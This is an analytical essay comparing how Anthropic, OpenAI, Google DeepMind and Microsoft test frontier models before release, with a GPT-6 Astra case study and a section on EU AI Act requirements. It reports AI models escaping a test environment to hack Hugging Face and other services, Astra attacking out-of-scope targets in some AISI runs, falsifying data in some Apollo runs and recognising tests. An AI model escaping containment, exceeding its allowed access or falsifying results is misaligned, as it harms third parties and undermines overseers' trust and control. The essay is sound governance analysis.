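The burden of proof partly addresses AI Lab Watch's criticism, since a company that cannot support a claim of safety has to strengthen its safeguards. But the company also judges whether those safeguards work. That judgment is important now because, according to a later post by the same author, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all say their best models might have dangerous biological abilities.

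Outside reviewers are another possible check on the release decision. The American and British government institutes tested Opus 4 before its release, and Anthropic promised them a nearly complete copy of the Capability Report. The institutes could have warned the company about a serious mistake, but they had no power to stop the release. Anthropic also planned a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. A reviewer could therefore find that Anthropic had completed every step and still think its decision was wrong.

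A more thorough review followed in October 2025, when Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. The report included reviews by Anthropic's stress-testing team and by METR, whose review gave readers an outside opinion on the argument itself. But the report came five months after the release, and no decision under the policy depended on it.

Anthropic has since given outsiders a larger role. Under its 2026 policy, it regularly publishes Risk Reports on its models, and some of these reports need outside review. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the Trust request such reviews and approve the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the new reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

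The Opus 4 release decision is some evidence that Anthropic can judge its own models fairly, because the company chose the stricter safeguards when the test results were unclear. But those safeguards were ready at launch, so Anthropic did not have to hold back a finished product to use them. The company could also have changed its rules if they had become too burdensome. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, acknowledges that the company has always been able to revise its policy, even though many people saw it as a binding promise.

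## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft divide the work

Anthropic's preliminary assessment compared a new model with an older one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly compare a new model with a danger level, while Microsoft first checks whether the model is unusually capable in general. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all have a slower second tier of testing, but they send models to it for different reasons.

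An invented example shows how much the reason matters. Suppose a developer believes a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and sets an alarm at 65. If each doubling of effective compute adds 6 points, as in the earlier examples, a model that reaches Anthropic's 4x trigger has gone through two doublings and gained 12 points.

| | Last fully tested model | New model | Gain | Full testing under the 12-point rule? | Full testing under the 65-point alarm? |
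|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20 | 36 | 16 | Yes | No |
| Developer B | 60 | 67 | 7 | No | Yes |

The 12-point rule would make developer A spend weeks testing a model that is far from dangerous, and would let developer B skip full testing of a model 13 points from the danger level. The alarm does better in both cases, but only if danger really begins at 80. A rule based on change works even when nobody knows where danger begins.

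### OpenAI: automated tests, then experts if needed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous capability. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a qualitatively new risk of such harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

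| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cyber security | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
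| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model that reaches the High level in biology or cyber security needs strong safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches the Critical level in any area also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

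The first tier begins when OpenAI plans a release that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards do not address. Such releases include every frontier model meant for outside users and significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers finetune it. Smaller updates count only if they bring an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. OpenAI does not quantify that increase, and someone has to notice it before the rule applies.

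Each model covered by these rules undergoes what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of skills that serve as proxies for the dangerous ability. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses requests, with the best scaffolds available, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

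The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It has three main options:

- It can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend the matching safeguards.
- If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model has not crossed and recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a deep dive, which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations.

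After a high score, the group can therefore skip the deep dive and go straight to stronger safeguards, which saves time and is more cautious. But it can also clear a model on automated tests alone, so a dangerous model that scores too low on them may never get a deep dive.

Deep dives are also meant to check the automated tests, but how well they do so depends on which models get them. Suppose OpenAI tests 20 models, 4 of them dangerous, and the automated tests flag 3 of the dangerous models and 5 harmless ones. Deep dives on all 8 flagged models would reveal the 5 false alarms, and OpenAI might respond by raising its indicative thresholds. But OpenAI would not learn that the tests had missed a dangerous model among the other 12, and the higher thresholds could cause the tests to miss more.

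To find such misses, OpenAI would have to run deep dives on some models that had passed. The framework mentions "periodic deeper dives", which could serve this purpose, but sets no schedule for them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It did not replace the earlier document, which OpenAI (2026) still described as the foundation of its approach. The new framework keeps the two kinds of test but uses three numbered risk tiers. For biological weapons, the upper two tiers have almost the same definitions as High and Critical. The new framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

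The May document is clearer about what automated tests can show. Like Anthropic, OpenAI writes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a model can pass them without having reached the threshold. OpenAI also reports that it has sometimes treated models as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this, whereas OpenAI says it has done so "out of an abundance of caution".

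OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them, which is a real check on the chief executive as long as the board learns of a doubtful decision in time. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not explicitly give its board the power to reverse decisions.

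OpenAI may soon change these rules. In August, after early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cyber security, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest. In November, OpenAI used that version's levels to rate GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

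OpenAI's practice has changed more than its written framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, so staff must consider the danger before colleagues start using the model for everyday work. OpenAI does not specify who must take part, saying only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

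### Google DeepMind: an alarm below the danger level

Google DeepMind had published four versions of its rules by July 2026, according to its own list. The newest, from April, was version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities that could make severe harm possible without safeguards. In cyber security, for example, a model reaches this level if it helps attackers enough to cause severe additional harm.

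Version 3.1 also added "tracked capability levels" for lesser but still significant harm. One applies to models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

Google gives a new frontier model a "critical capability assessment" before its first external release, but can make exceptions for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. The assessment consists mainly of early warning evaluations, which test how close the model is to each critical level. Each level has an alert threshold below it, meant to warn Google that a model might reach the level before the next assessment.

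In the invented example, the danger level was 80 and the alarm was at 65. That leaves enough room if scores rise by no more than 15 points between assessments, because a model that scores 64, just below the alarm, would be followed by one that scores at most 79. If progress speeds up to 20 points, the next model could score 84 before anyone runs the tests again. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small. Anthropic's old 6x buffer served the same purpose and also depended on a forecast of how fast models would improve.

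Updates to an existing model first go through a check that is much more like Anthropic's. Google compares the update with the last version that had a critical capability assessment, on factors such as size and general benchmark scores. It requires a new assessment only if the update is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. Under Anthropic's policy, meeting either of two criteria was enough. Google's second condition is sensible when a model is far from any threshold, but it lets the company skip the assessment because of a belief that the assessment might have shown to be wrong.

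Google also gives no numbers for this comparison, although the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, set out Google DeepMind's aim to test its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of finetuning progress.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but a plan may include changing the alert threshold if Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This makes sense if the first threshold was too low, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it. Outsiders can judge such a change only if Google publishes the old and new thresholds with its reasons.

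Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reached the alert threshold for cyber security, a sign that the series was approaching a critical level. Google therefore ran more cyber tests on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026, and kept safeguards for cyber and weapons risks, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

By October 2026 Google was less sure that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was safe without safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company as saying it could not rule out that the model was approaching the critical levels for cyber attacks and biological information and the tracked level for stealth. Google had added safeguards in response. These were a precaution, much like Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, since Google said only that the model might be approaching the levels.

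The three releases also show a limit of alert thresholds. Once a company's best model has reached a threshold, its successors usually will too, so the threshold no longer helps to decide which flagship models need a closer look. It can still help to decide which smaller models do.

To judge whether a model speeds up AI research, Google can check whether its own research is moving faster, because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up such research. By contrast, attackers may put more effort into eliciting dangerous biological help than Google's testers do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there has been no significant end-to-end acceleration, although Google has automated some parts of the work. This evidence is more direct than a test score, but it only becomes available after staff have begun using the model.

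Google says much less than OpenAI about who decides. Its framework requires an "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before release, but does not identify the people involved. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment. The criticism is fair, since that section is a single short paragraph.

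Google can also accept more risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, because Google's release would then add little danger. OpenAI has a similar exception with stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the rival model exists, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its safeguards, and keep them stronger than the rival's.

### Microsoft: general ability as a warning sign

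Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in its February 2026 edition, separates the tiers about as clearly as Anthropic did. The first is a leading-indicator assessment, which uses benchmarks of six general abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

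None of these directly measures the ability to help with weapons or cyber attacks. Microsoft considers them precursors of dangerous abilities and the most useful early warning now available. It plans to move towards more direct tests as those improve.

The assessment applies to any Microsoft model that counts as a frontier model under laws such as the EU's AI Act. It also applies when Microsoft finetunes its own or another company's model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft runs the tests during and after pretraining, after later training, and before release. It then repeats them at least every six months to catch improvements from finetuning and better tools. This timetable is firmer than Anthropic's promise to run preliminary assessments "routinely".

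Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" then undergoes a deeper capability assessment, but Microsoft does not say what scores would show these capabilities.

Microsoft has a useful rule that the best models must typically score below 70% on the benchmarks it chooses, which leaves room for a better model to stand out. But Microsoft has to replace its tests as models improve, and a score of 60% on this year's set may represent much more ability than 60% on last year's. This makes it harder to keep a consistent standard.

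General benchmarks can also miss a dangerous capability in a single field. A model with modest scores in mathematics and spatial understanding might still answer virology questions very well, especially after finetuning on specialist data, which could take far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even two tests in the same field can give conflicting results, as Claude Haiku 4.5's virology scores showed.

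The opposite error, a deeper assessment for a model that excels at mathematics but would be useless to a terrorist, costs only time.

In the deeper assessment, Microsoft tests directly for dangerous abilities, using finetuning, tools and other elicitation methods suited to the attackers it has in mind. It also considers factors outside the model, including what people can already do with open-weight models. It then rates each ability low, medium, high or critical. For autonomy, a low rating means the model can do software tasks that take a person less than an hour, and a medium rating means it can do tasks that take a few hours. A high rating includes the ability to do a range of general tasks that would take a person several days. Microsoft has not yet set such levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, which it added to the framework in 2026.

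Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review and stronger safeguards, after which Microsoft evaluates it again and expects a rating of low or medium. OpenAI dropped a similar practice in 2025, calling it "flawed" to repeat capability tests on a model with its safeguards on. A model may refuse a tester's standard questions and still answer someone who knows a jailbreak, so a lower rating is convincing only if testers have tried hard to get past the safeguards.

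The Executive Officers in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Staff have to argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. Microsoft promises to pause both development and release if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. It repeats a model's deeper assessment only if the model's risks change materially, for example because of new access to finetuning.

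### How much the rules settle in advance

Of the four companies, only Anthropic published a number for the step between testing tiers, although outsiders could not check its effective-compute estimates. OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds in advance but does not list them in its framework. Google describes the purpose of its alert thresholds without giving their values, and Microsoft relies on a general description.

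Unpublished cut-offs, like Anthropic's move away from fixed tests, let a company adapt, but they also make it easier to decide, after seeing the results, that a model needs no further testing. Mowshowitz sees all the leading developers moving towards overall judgments, which work if a company takes safety seriously but not if it only wants to look safe. He considers their decisions so far reasonable, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

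*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. This makes their wording more important. A regulator can easily check whether Microsoft repeated its tests within six months, but would find it much harder to prove that Google should have considered an improvement "material".

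The table compares the four schemes, using Anthropic's policy as it stood before February 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the first tier | New models routinely, existing ones as needed | A planned release that could reach a threshold not yet addressed | First external release of a frontier model, or an update that passes a check for change | Legal status as a frontier model, or large-scale finetuning |
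| What the first tier asks | How far has the model advanced since the last full test? | Do its scores suggest High or Critical ability? | Is it close to a critical level? | Is it highly capable in general? |
| What leads to the second tier | 4x effective compute, six months of improvements, or the Responsible Scaling Officer's decision | A request from the Safety Advisory Group | Reaching an alert threshold | "Frontier capabilities" on general benchmarks |
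| Who decides on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or designate; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "governance function" | Executive Officers or their delegates |
| Most likely way to miss a danger | A small advance crosses a nearby threshold, or an earlier mistake carries over | The automated tests miss an ability and nobody requests a deep dive | Progress outruns the buffer, or Google sets the alarm too high | A model has a narrow dangerous skill but unremarkable general scores |

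## GPT-6 Astra: from preliminary warning to release

In August 2026 OpenAI had to consider, for the first time, whether one of its models had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. Over the next four weeks it slowed work on the model, GPT-6 Astra, and tested it more thoroughly. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical in cyber security, then released it with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

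| Date | OpenAI's conclusion | Evidence it published | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It could not rule out Critical ability | A mention of recent tests and expert assessments, without scores | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Astra might be Critical | No new scores | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest training run on hold |
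| September 1 | Astra was Critical, but the safeguards were sufficient | A perfect benchmark score, results on newer problems, and successful attacks on a real browser and operating system | Announced limits on access |
| September 3 | The same | A full system card, including outside testers' results | Released the model |

### The July accident

The background to these decisions was an accident in July, when OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face hack until a week after it happened. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had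 not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Testing for a dangerous ability can therefore cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. To find a model's limits, testers often switch off its safeguards, give it powerful tools and set it very hard tasks. If a task is nearly impossible, attacking something outside the test may be the easiest way to get the answer. The July models were working on hard problems from ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Testers also need to know how capable a model is to decide how tightly to contain it, but they run the tests to find that out. This problem is worst in a preliminary assessment, when they know least about the model.

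This danger remains when outside testers are used. In August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. An independent testing company had set up the test wrongly and left the model with internet access, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

The safest approach is to contain every new frontier model as though it were dangerous until tests show otherwise. This is expensive and can make tests less realistic. For example, OpenAI now runs ExploitGym entirely offline, but a real attacker could let the model search the internet.

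### The preliminary warning

OpenAI announced its first finding about Astra on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*: it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

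OpenAI nevertheless immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the model's files. Anthropic had taken the same precaution with Claude Opus 4, but later in the process, when it was deciding how to release a finished model. OpenAI also had to decide how its own staff could keep working on Astra. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks.

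On August 18 OpenAI said that, as part of the slowdown, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. Smaller training runs and tests continued under the new rules.

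OpenAI gave both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down, but later said it had paused for two weeks after the incident to make its training systems more secure. The preliminary assessment led more clearly to the restrictions on Astra itself than to the pause.

Some coverage also made the finding sound more certain than it was. Forlini's August 18 article reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but the company's post that day said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. OpenAI was still gathering the evidence that would determine whether it did.

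OpenAI estimated that the slowdown's expanded monitoring alone required about 20% more computing power for the work it covered. Anthropic, by contrast, had said a few days earlier that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### What further testing added

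By September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra was Critical. It published the main results in *Path to Astra* (2026) and a fuller account two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Astra's most striking result was on ExploitBench, where it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. ExploitBench is a public benchmark based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets the details of each flaw and tries to turn it into an attack.

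This does not mean that every attempt succeeded. Each model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks. Even without partial credit, a model that succeeded on 60% of independent attempts would average about 99%, because the chance of failing five times in a row is 0.4^5, or about 1%.

OpenAI also had reason to doubt the score because the flaws were already public and might have been in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw recalled from training. Recalling old flaws is useful for attacking systems that nobody has updated, but the Critical threshold concerns new attacks on well-defended systems.

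OpenAI therefore built a replacement set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, while generating much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. These discoveries are better evidence of Critical ability than the perfect score, because Astra could not have learned them from its training data. But 20 flaws in one piece of software are a narrow sample.

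Other automated tests were broader. One was a public benchmark of 262 compiled programs that Astra had to analyse without seeing the source code. Its makers used privately developed software to avoid contamination. With four attempts each, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. In another test, which used software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for Sol. OpenAI had stopped using two older tests it had relied on to assess High ability, because models had reached the tests' ceiling.

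The expert-led assessments came closest to testing the threshold directly. OpenAI's security specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could search the web and use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that the copy of the browser they had tested lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed no more than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

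Testers who had stopped the browser experiment after a day would have recorded a failure, but 41 hours is still much shorter than the eight-week biology trial. A comprehensive cyber assessment can be quick because the model can carry out the dangerous task itself and a computer can check whether it worked. Biology trials take longer because people must learn skills and cells must grow.

These results left some doubt. One part of OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-defended systems, but the expert-led assessments described in the system card covered one browser and one operating system. The specialists also had to point out that the first browser attack would not have worked on the public version. An attacker could easily have made that correction, though, so the model's need for it is only weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's decision was reasonable given the combined evidence,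 but another company could have read "many" more strictly.

Astra refused to answer many of the biology questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counted each refusal as a correct answer. On one set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above OpenAI's warning level of 80%. Altogether, Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four tests for High biological ability. OpenAI treated Astra as High but not Critical in biology because it fell short on all four of the current tests for Critical. OpenAI also judged Astra to be below High in AI self-improvement.

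### What outside testers found

The security company Irregular confirmed that Astra was a large advance, but its results were less extreme than OpenAI's. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It also completed nine of ten longer attacks at least once, compared with six for Sol, and its average success rate on them was 59%. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol.

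However, in Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's successful attacks on a public browser release and a hardened operating system. The two teams may have defined "hardened" differently or given the model different amounts of time and help. Test results are a lower bound on ability, so OpenAI was right to give more weight to the successes. But Irregular's results suggest that Astra could not reliably break into every well-defended system.

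Outside testers also looked at what Astra might do without being asked. This mattered for the release because OpenAI was relying partly on the model's good behaviour to prevent another accident. OpenAI had built its own test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoy targets placed outside the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys 55.4% of the time, while Astra never attacked them.

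AISI got a less reassuring result when it simulated a difficult cyber test in which internet access appeared to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs (about 12%), Astra attacked targets outside the test, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs.

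Clear instructions therefore helped a lot, but a model that ignored OpenAI's decoys would still attack other targets in a different setting. AISI also found that Astra often suspected the environment was fake, though AISI was unsure how much this affected the model's behaviour. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, but AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated.

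Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, because it had little time and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI argued that a Critical model could be safe to release if its safeguards dealt with the risks of people misusing Astra for serious attacks and of Astra carrying out such attacks without permission. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders have only a public summary of that report, because OpenAI withheld details that might help attackers.

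The main protection against misuse was limiting what most customers could do. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that the widely available version helps people review and repair code but refuses more advanced requests, such as building an attack to prove that a flaw is real. Security professionals can apply for fuller access through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI opened first to a small group. In OpenAI's tests, the widely available version completed 2.4% of requests to build such attacks, while the Daybreak version completed 92%.

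This gives defenders a useful tool before attackers have an equivalent one, provided that OpenAI chooses the right users and nobody else gets past the restrictions. Without its additional safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts written to trick earlier models into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI found some new jailbreaks in its own searches and said it had addressed them. Four outside companies then found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI also said, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The models involved had been running inside the company without those safeguards.

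The preliminary warning was valuable because it gave OpenAI almost four weeks to strengthen these protections while testing continued. If the company had waited for a definite result on September 1, it would have had two days. Outsiders had only two days between the announcement that Astra was Critical and its release, and the full system card did not appear until release day.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

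The 2025 Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Some training and testing continued throughout August, and on August 28 the company restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. It announced that Astra was Critical on September 1.

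OpenAI can argue from the framework's wording that it was not required to halt in August. The duty to halt applied to a model that had reached Critical, and the company knew then only that Astra might have. The framework also required OpenAI to specify the safeguards, which it could do without stopping every experiment. By the time the company reached a firm conclusion, it had set stricter security rules, moved some work into safer environments and paused work that did not comply.

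The defence is weaker if the rule is meant to protect people from what a model can do, because Astra was dangerous before OpenAI finished assessing it. OpenAI had also written in the framework that models it only expected to reach Critical "should be treated with extreme caution" and needed additional safeguards during development. The August restrictions were a serious response to that requirement, but they were a partial pause.

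It is also unclear what standard the new safeguards had to meet. The framework refers to detailed examples of safeguards for High models, but for Critical cyber ability it contains only an instruction to halt until OpenAI has specified a standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced a rewrite on August 18 but released Astra about two weeks later, before publishing the new version. OpenAI itself therefore decided what the missing standard should be, whether Astra's safeguards met it, and whether to release the model.

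OpenAI interpreted its rule leniently. A 2025 reader of the framework would probably have expected OpenAI to halt more of its development and publish a standard before release. But a complete halt would have delayed some of the testing and safety work OpenAI needed to do. Stopping all development except that work would have been closer to the rule's purpose.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had a different complaint. It argued that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its latest releases. The group said this might have broken California law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The system card contains many tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions, but test results are not necessarily a risk assessment, because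 they may not explain how likely a serious loss of control is or why the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI was stricter with the next version. In late September it cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Those tests assessed the model's behavior, unlike the Critical finding in September, which was about GPT-6 Astra's capabilities.

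## What the law requires before release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under rules that it had written and could rewrite. Separately, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. California and New York mainly require developers to publish what they do. None of these laws requires developers to get a regulator's approval before release.

### A binding duty and a voluntary code

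The EU's AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires a company whose model poses "systemic risk" to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The company must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

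These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run, how long they should take or what result is good enough. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of this detail. The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the European Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

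Signatories acknowledge in the Code that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 reserves the "presumption of conformity" for official European standards, although CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as offering one. Signatories can still expect more trust and fewer information requests from the Commission.

### The Code's two levels of evaluation

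The Code calls its quick tests "lighter-touch" evaluations, and they can be fully automated. A company runs them throughout a model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It can define a trigger by time, training compute or stage of development, or by a change in who can use the model or which tools it has. Microsoft's promise to repeat its general benchmarks every six months is an example of a time-based trigger.

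The slower level is a full risk assessment. The company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyber attacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

A signatory must complete a full assessment before it places a new model on the EU market, even if lighter tests gave reassuring results. Worrying results can lead to an extra assessment during development. The pre-release requirement is stricter than Anthropic's old scheme, which let some models skip full testing. However, companies need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", and they decide which parts those are. A company that interprets that phrase broadly could reduce a full assessment to little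 more than a quick comparison with its last model.

Evaluations in a full assessment have to meet several standards that lighter ones do not:

- Results must be accurate, reproducible and informative about how the model behaves outside the test.
- Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do and the tools that real products will give the model. Testers must also minimise the risk that the model underperforms on purpose.
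- Testers must check how well the safeguards hold up against jailbreaks and further training, to the extent that the release decision depends on them.
- Testing teams need relevant expertise, enough computing power and staff, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, with two exceptions.

The Code gives question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples of tests but does not require any particular one, although some of the testing must be open-ended. A company could therefore complete a full assessment without an uplift study if it could defend its other methods as state of the art.

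Testers must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations. Samwald and colleagues give "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is an example, not a strict minimum, so a shorter test does not automatically breach the Code. The same standard covers outside evaluators, so if OpenAI counted Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra towards its commitment, it would have to explain why so short a period was enough.

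A company does not need outside evaluation if its model is similar to one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception stops a shortage of experts from blocking every release, but companies that start looking late should not be able to use it.

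### Deciding what risk is acceptable

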